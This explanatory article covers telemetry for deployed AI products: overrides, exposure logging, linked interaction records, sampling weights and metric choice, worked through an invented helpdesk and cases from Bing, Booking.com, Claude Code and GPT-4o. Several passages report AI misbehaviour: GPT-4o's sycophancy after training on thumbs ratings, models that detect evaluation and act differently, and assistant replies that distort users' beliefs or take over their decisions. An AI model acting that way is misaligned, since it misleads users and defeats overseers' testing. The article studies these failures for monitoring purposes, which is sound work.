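# Telemetry for AI products: what ignored predictions, reversed actions and error patterns show about whether a system works

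## What telemetry is and what it has to show

Telemetry is the automatic collection of data on how a deployed system behaves and how people use it. Before most computers were online, software companies learned about faults from volunteers who tried early versions. Fifty thousand people tested Windows 95 this way, according to Kästner's textbook *Machine Learning in Production* (2025). Once programs could reach the internet, they began to upload crash reports, and later also usage data, such as which features people used and how long they stayed on a screen. Web applications made collection even easier, because users' actions pass through the company's own servers.

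Telemetry for an AI product also records the product's predictions. In this field, "prediction" means any output of the AI part of a product, whether a label, a warning, a suggestion, a draft or a chosen action. Engineers want to know what the system predicted, what the user did next and what happened as a result.

*Intelligent Telemetry* (Hulten, 2018), a chapter of a handbook on building AI products, gives telemetry three purposes. The first is to check that the system works as its engineers intended: the model loads, it receives the right inputs, and its outputs lead to the right thing on the screen. The second is to find out whether users get good outcomes. An outcome is what finally happened to the user or the task, and it often becomes known only much later. The third is to gather data for improving the model.

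Telemetry used for that last purpose affects the product's future behaviour, so misreading a signal can do damage. In 2025 OpenAI reported that an update to GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, had made the chatbot flatter users excessively. One cause it named was an additional training signal based partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Users can give a bad answer a thumbs-up because it pleases them. *Designing the Future of User Feedback for Generative AI* (Frik, Bernd and colleagues, 2026) uses the GPT-4o case to explain why feedback needs careful handling.

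### What tests before release miss

Before release, developers usually judge a model by running it on examples whose right answers they know. Wu and Kästner (2024) point out in *Testing in Production*, lecture slides for a course at Carnegie Mellon University, that the test examples come from the same population as the training examples, but real users' inputs may not. Test examples also leak into the training data quite often, which inflates the score.

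Kästner's textbook describes an imaginary start-up whose speech-recognition models beat their rivals on academic test data. The start-up's customers then send in noisier recordings, and the team cannot see how well the models are working unless a customer complains. Kästner considers live data the best test set because they represent real use by definition and did not exist when the developers trained the model.

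Generative models can also produce different outputs from the same input, so a system that passed a test once may fail on the same question next week. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology report *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) mentions models that detect when someone is evaluating them. Such models may behave differently in ordinary use.

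When ordinary software fails, it usually crashes or returns an error code, and an engineer gets a message. An AI system can keep returning well-formed answers while the answers get worse. Hulten describes an especially hard-to-find kind of bug, in which the model runs under slightly different conditions from those in which its engineers built it. The model then makes avoidable mistakes without crashing or returning an error.

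Claude Code, Anthropic's assistant for programmers, declined silently in the spring of 2026. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces users' complaints to three changes. On March 4, the company lowered the default amount of reasoning to cut waiting times. On March 26, it shipped a change meant to discard the model's old reasoning once, when a user returned to a session after more than an hour. A bug made the program discard it again at every later turn, and Claude began to repeat itself and lose track of what it was doing. On April 16, Anthropic added an instruction to keep answers short, which lowered the quality of the code.

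The bug of March 26 had got past human and automated code review, unit tests, end-to-end tests and use by Anthropic's own staff. The instruction on length had gone through several weeks of internal testing with no drop in the evaluations the company ran; when engineers later tried a broader set, one evaluation showed a fall of 3%. Anthropic credits users who sent in specific, reproducible reports with leading it to the causes. Even so, engineers could not at first tell those reports from the normal run of complaints. Each change had affected a different slice of the traffic on a different schedule, and together they looked like a vague, uneven decline. (A slice is a subset of inputs with something in common, such as a language, a device or a topic. An average over all inputs can hide a bad failure in one slice.)

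Something similar had happened in August and September 2025, when three infrastructure bugs intermittently worsened Claude's answers, according to Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues*. Anthropic said its evaluations had missed the problems users were reporting, partly because Claude often recovers well from isolated mistakes. Both accounts concern failures that somebody eventually found, so we can't tell from them how many are never found.

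Few studies have measured how well monitoring catches such failures. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues, 2026) reviews 94 academic and industry sources. Of the 78 that present an approach or a tool, 45 contain no formal evaluation of it, 24 report offline or controlled tests, and only nine evaluate monitoring in live production. The case for monitoring live systems is therefore much stronger than the evidence for any particular monitoring method.

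Scale makes the problem worse. A system that is right 95% of the time, which would please many people who train models, makes 50,000 mistakes a day if it handles a million interactions a day. One person who uses a 97% accurate system twenty times a day encounters about four mistakes a week. Whether that is tolerable depends on how much harm each mistake does and how easily the user can recover, which accuracy figures don't measure. Nobody can read through a million interactions to find the 50,000 bad ones, so a team needs signals that point to them.

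### Accuracy, outcomes and goals

An example will make the rest easier to follow, though the product and all its figures are invented. A company's helpdesk receives 200,000 tickets a month. An AI assistant files each ticket under a category, such as billing or passwords. Staff can change the category, and they do so for 4% of tickets, or 8,000 a month. The assistant also drafts a reply to each ticket, which staff can use or ignore.

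Someone who asks whether this assistant works may be asking whether the model is accurate (it files a complaint about an invoice under billing), whether users get what they wanted (a corrected invoice for the customer, less typing for the staff member), or whether the product meets its goal (such as a lower cost per resolved ticket). People often treat a good answer to one of these questions as a good answer to the others.

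A model can be accurate without helping the people it is meant to serve. Hulten imagines a system that points out broken bones in X-rays. Suppose it correctly identifies very subtle breaks but doctors still do not treat them, so patients gain nothing. Perhaps the system has made so many mistakes on other subtle breaks that doctors have stopped trusting it there, in which case the model needs to improve. Or the marking on the screen may be too faint for doctors to notice, in which case the display needs to be bolder. A count of correct detections would not help anyone choose between these fixes. Naveed and colleagues give a commercial example, a recommendation model whose offline accuracy stays stable while its users grow less satisfied.

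In a 2019 paper that Wu and Kästner discuss, researchers at the travel site Booking.com compared many models with different purposes and found no correlation between a model's gain in offline tests and its gain in business value. The proposed reasons are only hypotheses: a model may already deliver all the value it can, an improvement may reach very few users, or the developers may have tuned a stand-in measure instead of the real target. The paper's title describes the models as successful, so the result probably does not extend to bad ones. If the helpdesk assistant misfiled half of all tickets, better accuracy would surely increase business value.

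Broad questions about a product's success are often easier to answer, because companies already have data on sales, subscriptions and returning users. According to Kästner, checking whether the model's predictions were correct is usually much harder, and it is also hard to trace a product's success or failure to one component.

### Learning whether a prediction was right

Wu and Kästner teach four ways to find out how accurate a deployed system is. The most laborious is an audit sample, a random draw of live interactions that qualified people check for correctness. This works wherever people could label the training data, and the sample is usually enough for a reasonably confident estimate of accuracy. But the expense recurs for as long as the checking continues, and the reviewers may see private material.

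A team can also let users report mistakes, or ask users about them. Ratings, reports and answers to such questions are explicit feedback, meaning what users say about an output. Wu and Kästner tell students to expect little explicit feedback, with a disproportionate share of complaints. Kästner suggests that in a heavily used product, asking about one prediction in ten thousand might bring in enough answers for a useful accuracy score. A complaint button intrudes less, but it collects no praise and misses many problems. A team can still use the rate of complaints to compare two versions of a model.

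Implicit feedback is what users' behaviour suggests about an output, and collecting it requires nothing extra of them. Kästner's running example is software that writes up the minutes of video calls. If the host deletes an item before sending the minutes round, the item was probably wrong or irrelevant. If the host goes back to writing minutes by hand, the whole feature may be failing. But some edits do not correct errors, such as when the host adds a point that people settled privately after the call. An untouched item is not necessarily correct either, because the host may never have read it.

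Sometimes a team can check a prediction just by waiting for the outcome. *Data Distribution Shifts and Monitoring* (2022) gives the example of Google Maps: when a trip ends, Google has the actual driving time and can compare it with the predicted arrival time. The wait is short for a drive, but an estimate of a house's value may go unchecked for years until the house is sold. Kästner adds the complication that a prediction can change what it predicts. If a site forecasts that air fares will rise, more people may buy tickets at once, pushing fares up further.

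Kästner also describes shadow execution, for systems meant to take over work from people. The model makes predictions on live inputs while people keep doing the job, and nobody acts on its output. At the hypothetical helpdesk, engineers would compare the assistant's categories with the ones staff chose unaided.

Most of these methods measure something that only tends to correlate with correctness. That can be enough to track a trend. If the share of changed categories at the helpdesk rose from 4% to 6% the day after an update, the engineers would have reason to investigate. But they would be wrong to conclude from the original 4% that the assistant files 96% of tickets correctly.

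### Ignoring, reversing and accepting

Helpdesk staff can respond to a prediction in a few ways, one of which is to ignore it. A prediction is ignored when the user had it on screen and could have reacted to it, but did not act on it. Having that chance to react is called exposure. It matters because the team can't judge the quality of a draft reply from a user's inaction if the draft never loaded.

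Users may reverse an action, which means undoing it after the system has taken it or after a user has taken it on the system's advice. For example, if an assistant files a ticket under billing and a staff member moves it to passwords, the staff member has reversed the assistant's filing. "Override" is a wider term for a user's decision to go against a prediction. Studies of medical alerts also count ignored alerts as overrides.

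Users may also accept an output, by sending a draft unedited or leaving a category unchanged. They may do so after a careful check or without checking. Over-reliance means accepting wrong outputs that a check would have caught. An invisible failure is one where the user gives no overt sign that anything went wrong. To study any of these reactions, the team needs an interaction record, which links the data on a single use.

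Two numbers describe how well a reaction indicates an error. The example below uses changed categories and assumes that experts could check all 200,000 of the month's tickets. The assistant and the counts are invented.

| | Category was wrong | Category was right | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Staff changed it | 6,000 | 2,000 | 8,000 |
| Staff left it alone | 9,000 | 183,000 | 192,000 |
| Total | 15,000 | 185,000 | 200,000 |

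The positive predictive value of a signal is the share of flagged cases that are errors. Staff changed 8,000 categories, of which 6,000 were wrong, so the value is 6,000 ÷ 8,000, or 75%. Staff changed the other 2,000 for other reasons. Perhaps the customer raised a new problem halfway through, and the first category had been right at the time.

The recall of a signal is the share of all errors that it flags. Staff changed 6,000 of the assistant's 15,000 errors, so the recall is 40%. The other 9,000 tickets stayed in the wrong place. The assistant's true error rate is 7.5%, nearly twice the 4% estimated by counting changes.

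A signal can do well on one number and badly on the other. If staff changed a category only when the mistake was obvious, almost every change would mark a real error, but most errors would go unmarked. An engineer could still use the changes to find wrong examples to study, but a manager couldn't use them to measure how often the assistant fails.

Telemetry supplies only the totals in the right-hand column of the table, 8,000 changed and 192,000 left alone. To find out how many in each group were right or wrong, somebody has to open tickets and check them, including some of the 192,000.

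## Choosing measures that follow from the product's goals

The helpdesk in the example can count changed categories from the first day, because staff make the changes in the company's own software. But the company bought the assistant to solve customers' problems at a lower cost, and a count that happens to be available may have little to do with that. It is safer to start with the goal and then choose what to count.

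*Setting and Measuring Goals*, a chapter of Kästner's textbook, separates the goals of the organisation, the whole system, its users and the model. Kästner advises developers to align these goals and, ideally, to state them in measurable terms. The goals can conflict, as they would if staff at the helpdesk cut costs by closing tickets while customers still had the problems they had reported.

### From a goal to a number

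The team starts by writing down a goal that the product could fail to meet, such as "spend less staff time on each ticket without making more customers ask twice." A goal like "improve support with AI" is too vague, because almost any result could count as meeting it.

Then the team defines success, which here means that the customer's problem stays solved. The helpdesk can't observe this directly, since a customer whose invoice is still wrong may give up without writing again. It therefore needs early signs that correlate with the outcome, which managers call leading indicators. One could be whether the customer writes again about the same problem within two weeks. Before relying on this measure, the team could phone a few hundred customers who did not write again and ask whether their problem had gone away.

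What remains is to define the measure exactly. *Testing in Production* splits this work into the metric, the data collection and the "operationalization", which is the rule for getting from the data to the number. For the helpdesk, the metric is the share of closed tickets after which the customer came back with the same problem. The data are the ticket log, with the customer, the category and the times of opening and closing. The rule needs more thought than it seems to. Suppose staff close 200,000 tickets in a month and customers reopen 12,000 of them within 14 days, which gives 6%. After another 8,000 tickets, customers open a new ticket under the same category instead. If the analyst counts those too, the rate is 10%. (These figures are invented, like all the helpdesk's figures.)

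The second version is closer to the outcome, but it relies on categories that the assistant chooses. If the assistant files a customer's first ticket under billing and the second, about the same invoice, under passwords, the repeat isn't counted. A less accurate assistant could thus produce a better-looking rate. The team could avoid this by counting any new ticket from the same customer, though this would include some unrelated ones.

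### Five measures for an X-ray system

Hulten's imaginary system for finding broken bones shows why one measure is rarely enough. The goal is that patients with broken bones get treatment. Hulten would record how long doctors look at X-rays and how many treatments they order, separately for X-rays on which the system has marked a break and those on which it hasn't. He would also count the patients who come back for treatment of a break that the system had marked but the doctor had decided not to treat.

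Suppose doctors order few treatments for the marked X-rays. Hulten does not spell out how to combine the measures, but they should fall into roughly these patterns:

| Why doctors order few treatments | Time spent on marked X-rays | Untreated patients who return with a break |
|---|---|---|
| The model marks bones that are not broken | Longer than on unmarked ones | Few |
| Doctors do not notice the marks | About the same as on unmarked ones | Many |
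| Doctors notice the marks but do not trust them | Longer at first, then shorter as trust falls | Many |

Engineers can use the returning patients to tell a wrong model from a good one that doctors are not using. Viewing times are weaker evidence. A suspicious-looking bone holds a doctor's attention with or without a mark, so engineers should compare the times with those for similar X-rays from before the system arrived. Doctors who have long distrusted the marks may also pass over them as quickly as doctors who never saw them. In that case, engineers would need to look at how viewing times changed over time, or ask the doctors.

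Treatments ordered for unmarked X-rays reveal breaks that doctors found and the model missed. Neither this count nor the count of returning patients includes breaks that both the doctor and the model missed. To find those, the hospital would also have to track patients who return after an unmarked X-ray. Even then, it would miss patients who go to another hospital and small breaks that heal without treatment.

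### Better models without more bookings

A team that skips all this and just makes its model more accurate may not get better results. *150 successful machine learning models*, by Bernardi, Mavridis and Estevez (2019), found no link between the two at Booking.com. The researchers first scored old and new versions of a model offline. For models that sort cases into classes, the score measured how well they ranked positive cases above negative ones. For models that order a list, it measured how near the top they put the right item. The company then compared the versions in randomised trials, using business measures such as the share of visitors who booked.

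Data Science Central's *Surprise*, a commentary on the paper, reports a correlation of −0.1 between offline gain and business gain across the study's 23 classifiers and rankers. With so few models, a standard calculation gives a plausible range from about −0.4 to +0.3, so the data rule out a strong positive link but allow a modest one. The models were still worth having, since Bernardi and colleagues found that projects with machine learning tended to bring higher returns than the company's other successful projects.

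The researchers proposed four explanations. One is that improving the model further may add no more value. Another is that a new model may agree with the old one so often that few visitors see any difference, which also leaves too few people in the trial to detect a gain. A third is that very accurate predictions may unsettle customers, which the researchers compared to the "uncanny valley", the discomfort people feel at robots that look almost human.

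The remaining explanation is that the developers trained the model on a stand-in for the goal. Booking.com wanted bookings, but clicks are more plentiful and arrive sooner. One model trained on clicks learned to recommend hotels very similar to the one the visitor was already looking at. Visitors clicked on them, presumably to compare them, but had so many near-identical choices that fewer of them booked. Training on a stand-in can therefore reduce bookings, whereas the business only misses a gain when a model can add no more value or rarely disagrees with the old one.

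Speed can matter as well. When Booking.com deliberately slowed its service, increasing waiting time by about 30% reduced conversions by about 0.5%. A larger model could therefore be more accurate but lose bookings because visitors wait longer.

### The Bing bug

Measures of business success can mislead too. *Trustworthy Online Controlled Experiments* (Kohavi, Deng and colleagues, 2012) describes a bug in an experiment at Bing, Microsoft's search engine, that gave some users very poor results. Distinct queries per user rose by more than 10%, and revenue per user by more than 30%. Bing's executives had set query share and revenue per search among their top long-term goals, so by the obvious measures the bug looked like a large improvement.

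Users who could not find an answer searched again, which added queries. Users also clicked on more ads, because the ads had become more relevant compared with the search results. The researchers compare this to a shop that raises its prices and earns more until customers go elsewhere.

To choose a better measure, they broke the number of queries into its parts. (A query is distinct unless the same user has just made it within the last half hour.)

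Distinct queries per month = users per month × sessions per user × distinct queries per session

An experiment can't show whether a better search engine attracts more users, because the engineers decide how many people go into each group. This rules out the number of users as a measure. The number of queries per session is ambiguous, because more queries may mean that users are struggling, but fewer may mean that they have given up. A session starts with a query and ends after 30 minutes without activity. The researchers would reduce the number of queries per session only if users still completed their task.

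That leaves sessions per user, which should rise with satisfaction because satisfied people come back to a search engine more often. A bug that makes them search three times for one answer does not by itself create a new session. Bing therefore made sessions per user a key part of the measure it used to judge experiments. The researchers wanted to raise revenue without hurting such measures.

This choice assumes that a better experience will eventually bring in more users, which the experiments could not test. For several of Bing's key measures, the researchers also found that running an experiment longer did not make the estimated effect more precise. A measure that suits a search engine may not suit other products. People may return to a chatbot because it flatters them, whereas they return to a search engine because it found what they needed.

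### Thumbs-up for a flatterer

OpenAI met this problem with the GPT-4o update of April 2025. The company trains its models partly by reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers, several reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update's changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear). A new signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings probably made the shift worse. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

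OpenAI called this an early assessment. The update also changed how the model used memory and fresher data, and the company did not report how much the ratings or the other changes each contributed.

OpenAI's checks before release also went wrong, partly because they relied on ratings, which had already helped to train the model. Offline evaluations looked good, and in a trial with a small number of users, thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use suggested that people liked the new model. If users reward flattery, a model that has learned to flatter will do well in such a trial. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its release process and decided to go ahead.

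OpenAI finished releasing the update on Friday, April 25. By Sunday, early usage and internal signals, including user feedback, had made the problem clear. That night the company changed the model's standing instructions, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. In its first public statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI admitted that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and overlooked how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time.

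The company then promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process. It also said it would consider stopping a launch over behaviour problems, such as deception or an unsuitable personality, based on proxy measures or testers' judgement, even when trials with users looked good. It planned an optional early-testing phase in which users could give direct feedback.

### Ratings that conflict with users' interests

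OpenAI's account covers one update at one company. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for a similar conflict in ordinary use of Anthropic's assistant, Claude. They searched for conversations with "disempowerment potential", in which the assistant might distort a user's picture of reality, make moral judgements for the user, or take over decisions that depend on the user's own values. Examples include confirming a user's belief that they are the target of a government plot and writing all of a user's romantic messages.

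Severe cases were rare in the 1.5 million conversations studied, which came from one week of December 2025. About one in 1,300 had severe potential for distorting reality, one in 2,100 for distorting value judgements and one in 6,000 for distorting actions, according to Anthropic's summary of the study. An AI model, Claude Opus 4.5, classified the conversations. More than 95% of its ratings fell within one level of a human's rating, but the scale has only four levels, so the model and the human could often have disagreed about whether a case was moderate or severe.

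The researchers also examined a separate set of more than 500,000 interactions that users had rated thumbs up or down. For all three kinds, conversations with moderate or severe potential got a larger share of thumbs-up than average. But ratings were well below average when the conversation contained signs that the user had actually acted against their own values or adopted a judgement that was not theirs. Those signs often included regret, as when users said they should have trusted their own intuition before sending a message Claude had drafted.

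The exception was users who seemed to have adopted false beliefs, who went on rating their conversations favourably. This is expected, since someone who knew the belief was false would no longer hold it. Ratings can record harm that users have noticed by the time they rate, but a team that relies on ratings will miss the users whom the assistant has misled.

The evidence is limited because people who leave ratings may differ from other users. Anthropic thinks they over-represent very good and very bad conversations. Each rating applied to a whole conversation, so users may have given a high rating for something harmless in it. The researchers also did not know how the same users would have rated a more balanced answer. They checked whether the result came from particular subjects, such as relationships, and found the same pattern in every domain.

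Training on people's preferences does not necessarily make this behaviour worse. Sharma and colleagues tested a preference model, which developers use to score answers during training, that had been trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. They wrote 360 artificial prompts likely to draw out disempowering replies, sampled 32 answers to each from Claude Sonnet 4.5, and used the preference model to select among them. Selecting from more answers neither reduced the share of disempowering replies nor raised it much.

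### The case for engagement and ratings

Despite these cases, clicks, return visits and thumbs are still worth tracking. OpenAI still regards ratings as useful, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. User feedback also helped expose the bad update within two days. In the disempowerment study, ratings fell when users recognised that they had been harmed. And Bing's preferred measure, sessions per user, is itself a measure of engagement.

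Signals such as a thumbs-down are valuable largely because they arrive within seconds, whereas the helpdesk needs two weeks to learn whether a customer has written again. Speed matters because most ideas fail. Kohavi and colleagues report that only a third of the ideas tested at Microsoft improved the measures they were meant to improve. A team that waited months to judge each idea would test very few.

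Sometimes a simple measure is also close to the goal. Microsoft tested six designs for a search box that sent visitors from its property website to partner sites, and judged them by revenue per user. The site earned most of its money from these referrals, and the winning design raised revenue by almost 10%. Nothing in the researchers' account suggests that visitors were worse off.

Hulten also wants telemetry to show whether people who use the AI part of a product more become more engaged or more profitable over time. Such a link wouldn't prove that the AI caused the increase, because keen users may use every feature more. A rise in engagement is good if people are getting what they came for, but the rise alone doesn't show that they are.

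### Pairing each measure with a check

Bing's revenue later jumped again when engineers tried a new layout for the titles of ads, an idea that had waited in the backlog for more than six months. Within hours, an automatic alert warned that revenue was too high. The gain was real this time, although such alerts usually point to a serious bug, such as charging advertisers twice. As Kohavi, Tang and Xu recount in their 2020 book, also called *Trustworthy Online Controlled Experiments*, revenue rose by 12%, worth over $100 million a year in the United States alone. The layout did no significant harm to the main measures of users' experience, and repeated experiments gave the same result. Revenue per user had also risen after the earlier bug, so Bing could not have decided which change to keep by looking only at revenue.

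For every measure a team tries to improve, it should work out how the number could improve while users or the business end up worse off, and then track a second measure that would get worse in that case. Kohavi and colleagues similarly warn against choosing a measure that a team could easily improve by doing something plainly wrong for the business.

The second measure should draw on different evidence from the first. Had OpenAI checked its thumbs data against another set of thumbs data, it might have learned only that users still enjoyed the flattery. A test with known false claims, on which the right response is to disagree, would have been a better partner. For the helpdesk, the pairs might look like this:

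| Measure to improve | How it could improve while customers lose | Measure to track beside it |
|---|---|---|
| Staff time per ticket | Staff close tickets before solving the problem | Customers who write again within 14 days |
| Share of categories left unchanged | Staff stop checking the categories | Wrong categories in an audit sample |
| Share of drafts sent unedited | Staff send drafts without reading them | Errors that experts find in a sample of sent replies |
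| Customers' ratings of replies | Replies promise refunds that the company will not pay | Promised refunds that never arrive |

A team can only choose measures for failures it has thought of. OpenAI's testers noticed something was off even though they had no measure for it. That is a reason to keep people looking at actual outputs and to let their doubts delay a release.

The team should also decide beforehand how much worse the second measure may get. Suppose an update to the assistant cuts staff time from nine minutes per ticket to eight, saving 200,000 minutes a month, but the share of tickets after which customers write again rises from 10% to 13%. The 6,000 extra tickets take up 48,000 of the minutes saved. The company is still 152,000 minutes ahead, so a manager who looked only at staff time would keep the update. But the update fails the company's stated goal, which was to save time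 without making more customers ask twice.

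## What to record about each interaction

After the update that saved the helpdesk a minute per ticket, more customers wrote again about the same problem. To find out why, engineers would need to know which version of the assistant handled each ticket, what it predicted, what the staff member saw and did, and whether the customer came back. The software has to log most of this at the time, because a draft shown on a screen otherwise leaves no trace.

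The table shows a complete interaction record for one ticket from the fictional helpdesk. The customer had written that they could not log in to download an invoice.

| Field | Record for this ticket | Question the team could not answer without it |
|---|---|---|
| Identifier | Ticket 48213, prediction 1 | Which action and outcome belong to this prediction? |
| Time | 3 November 2026, 09:14:07 | Did the trouble start before or after a given change? |
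| Context | Web form, English, existing customer; link to the message | On what kinds of ticket does the assistant fail? |
| Versions | Model 7, prompt 12, interface 31 | Which change made results worse? |
| Prediction and confidence | Billing, 62%; second choice passwords, 31% | Does the assistant fail when it is unsure, or also when it is sure? |
| Display | "Billing" in a menu above the message; no confidence figure | What did the staff member have to go on? |
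| Exposure | Menu in view from 09:20:15 | Could the staff member have reacted? |
| Action and delay | Staff member 17 changed the category after 41 seconds | Did anyone object, and how quickly? |
| Correction | From billing to passwords | What did the staff member think was right? |
| Outcome | Closed the same day; no new message by 17 November | Did the customer's problem stay solved? |
| Sampling | Weight 1 | How many tickets does this record stand for? |

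The draft reply to the same customer would get a record of its own, with the same ticket number and "prediction 2".

The recorded context should be what the model received at the time. If a customer adds a second problem to a ticket a day later, an engineer who opens the ticket the next week may blame the assistant for missing something that wasn't in its input.

Each part of the system needs its own version number because it can change while the others stay the same. None of the three changes that worsened Claude Code in the spring of 2026 was a new model, so a log with only the model's name would have shown no change. The interface needs a version number too, because if designers move the category menu to a second page, staff may change fewer categories even though the assistant is no more accurate.

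The delay before a change helps engineers interpret it. A staff member who moves a ticket within a minute has probably spotted a mistake. A change three days later is more likely to reflect a new problem the customer has raised.

### Exposure

A company can easily log that its model produced an output, because that happens on its own servers. The page or app has to report whether the output came into view on the person's screen. The helpdesk might count a draft as seen once at least half of it has been visible for a full second. This would show that the staff member had a chance to read the draft, but not that they read it.

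Suppose the assistant writes 200,000 drafts a month and staff send 60,000 of them. If staff had only 120,000 of the drafts in view, they used half of what they saw, and the overall rate of 30% understates how useful they found the drafts. In this example, the exposure log records that 30,000 drafts loaded only after staff had sent their own replies, and another 50,000 were in a collapsed panel that staff never opened.

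Engineers who saw only the 30% figure might spend months improving the model's writing. A faster server and an open panel would add 40,000 used drafts a month if staff used the drafts they now miss at the same rate as the ones they see. The actual gain would probably be smaller, since staff who leave the panel folded may be the ones who find drafts least helpful.

Exposure data can also go missing in a way that makes the product look better than it is. Hulten describes a user whose experience is so bad that they switch off the computer. If the program sends its telemetry only when the user closes it properly, that user's data never arrive. Sending each event as it happens reduces the loss.

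### Linking the parts

According to Hulten, telemetry for improving a model must contain the user's context, the prediction and the experience it led to, the user's action, and the outcome. Engineers must also be able to look up all four together for any one interaction. At the helpdesk, the assistant's log would hold the context and prediction, the ticketing software would hold the action, and the customer database would hold the outcome. An identifier common to all three systems lets engineers join the records.

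Separate totals of category changes and repeat messages can't replace a record that links the two for each ticket. Suppose staff changed the category of 8,000 tickets out of 200,000, and customers wrote again about 20,000. If 2,400 of those repeat messages were about changed tickets, the repeat rate would be 30% for changed tickets and about 9% for the rest. If only 800 were, the rate would be 10% for both groups. The totals are the same in both cases, but misfiling may be causing customers to write again in the first and probably isn't in the second. Even a linked record would not prove that misfiling was the cause, because confusing tickets may be harder both to file and to solve.

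Singh, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Disagreement*, propose a linked record for AI systems that recommend treatments to clinicians:

I = (s, r, δ, a, k, c, o)

Here s is the patient's state, r the system's recommendation, δ the clinician's response, a the action the clinician took, k the clinician, c the clinician's payment contract, and o the outcome after a set time, such as blood pressure after 30 days. The response δ takes one of three values. "Accept" means that the clinician carried out the recommendation unchanged, so a equals r. "Modify" means that they took a different but related action, and "reject" means that they chose an alternative that may be unrelated to the recommendation. A modification is especially informative because it gives engineers both the recommendation and the action the clinician preferred.

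The record includes the clinician and the contract because the same rejection can have different causes. In the researchers' example, the system recommends starting a drug for heart failure, and the clinician refers the patient to a cardiologist instead. If the clinic is paid for each appointment, the referral brings in money. When a clinic is paid for good outcomes instead, a clinician who still refers may never have started a patient on this drug. If 35 of 50 clinicians rejected the recommendation because they lacked practice with the drug, a system that learned only from the rejections would stop recommending a drug that was right for the patients.

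Clinicians do not record why they responded as they did, so engineers must infer the reason from patterns across many records. Singh and colleagues developed the framework while working on a live system at the company Altitude and have not yet reported how accurate its predictions are, but the basic idea applies to other products. At the helpdesk, for example, a staff member whose bonus depends on closing tickets quickly has a reason to leave a wrong category uncorrected.

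### Keeping only some of the records

At 10 kilobytes each, a month of the helpdesk's records would take up only two gigabytes, so it doesn't need to discard any to save space. But a product with a hundred million uses a day can't cheaply keep everything, and even a small company may not want to store so much private text. The usual solution is sampling, which means keeping only a random subset of the records.

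Hulten recommends combining all the data from 0.1% of users with 1% of the events from all users. For a product with a million users who each produce 100 events a month, this keeps all 100,000 events from 1,000 users and about a million events sampled across all users.

If engineers keep every event from 1,000 users, they can follow whole sessions and might see someone ask the same question three times and then give up. If they instead kept each event independently with a 1% chance, they would catch all three attempts only once in a million times. The 1% sample is better for totals and for problems that affect few people, since the 1,000 users may include hardly anyone who writes in Icelandic. Engineers should analyse the two samples separately, because each event represents 1,000 events in the first sample and 100 in the second.

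Rare cases often need a higher sampling rate. Hulten imagines a library where 100 popular books account for half of all loans and about 20,000 other books account for the rest. A 10% sample of a month's loans would contain plenty of data on the popular books but none on 15,000 of the others. Keeping 1% of the loans of popular books and every loan of the rest might take about the same space and be far more useful for recommending books.

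### Weights

Teams often want to keep more of the interactions in which something seems to have gone wrong. Suppose the helpdesk keeps all 8,000 tickets that staff moved to a different category and a random 2% (3,840) of the other 192,000. Then 68% of the 11,840 stored records have a changed category, though staff changed the category of only 4% of all tickets.

To correct for this, an analyst weights each record by one divided by its chance of being sampled. Every changed ticket is kept, so each has a weight of 1, while unchanged tickets have a 0.02 chance of being kept, so each has a weight of 50.

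| | Stored records | Weight | Tickets they represent |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Staff changed the category | 8,000 | 1 | 8,000 |
| Staff left it alone | 3,840 | 50 | 192,000 |
| Total | 11,840 | | 200,000 |

Dividing 8,000 by 200,000 gives 4% again. The analyst must apply the same weights to anything else they calculate from these records, such as the share of tickets in French or the assistant's average confidence.

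Sampling only works if each record includes the sampling rule that applied to it, as Hulten insists. If an engineer raises the sampling rate for unchanged tickets from 2% to 4%, changed tickets fall from 68% to 51% of the stored records, even though staff are behaving as before. An analyst who didn't know about the new rule might conclude that the assistant had improved.

Weights can't restore the detail that sampling loses. If 500 unchanged tickets a month come from customers in Portugal, the sample will contain about ten of them, give or take three, so the weighted estimate would fall between roughly 350 and 650 about two times in three.

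The 2% sample should contain about 180 of the 9,000 errors that staff left alone, and reviewers could find them by checking it. If the helpdesk kept only the changed tickets, where staff found problems, it would have no record of these errors.

Sampling by reaction also means waiting until people have had time to react. A record made at 09:14 can't show that somebody will change the category at 09:20, and the helpdesk has to wait until two weeks after closing to see whether the customer has written again. It would therefore keep every record until then and afterwards discard most of the uneventful ones.

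Finally, Hulten advises collecting a small uniform sample across all use, such as 0.01% of interactions, and comparing the other samples with it. This guards against an outdated sampling policy. Engineers may choose 1,000 typical users to follow closely, but a year later the product may have ten times as many users, including less technical people and people in other countries. The right sampling rate depends on the number of interactions. At the helpdesk, 0.01% would be 20 tickets a month, too few for any comparison, whereas 1% would be 2,000. Staff would probably have changed about 80 of those, or 4%. If the estimate from the weighted records were 7% instead, the engineers would know to look for a mistake in the weights.

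### Shared formats

A common format lets a company change its tools without rebuilding its telemetry. OpenTelemetry, an open-source project that defines such formats for software generally, is developing one for generative AI. Its *Gen AI* lists fields for the conversation, the prompt's name, the agent's version, the messages to and from the model, and any evaluation scores. Separate fields record which model the program requested and which one responded, since these can differ.

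The list has no field for what appeared on the screen or what the user did about it. A team that adopted it unchanged could study the assistant's outputs in detail and still not know whether anybody used them. The team would have to add fields for display, exposure, action, correction and outcome. *Adoption Telemetry* (Young, 2026) finds a similar gap in commercial monitoring tools. They track response times, costs and output quality, and some now also collect user feedback, but they can't show why people stop using a system.

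The format is also unfinished. Wang (2026), in *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions*, reports that the project moved it to a separate repository in June 2026 so that it could develop at its own pace. In August it still had the status "Development" and no official release. Field names may change, so a team would be wise to note which version each record follows.

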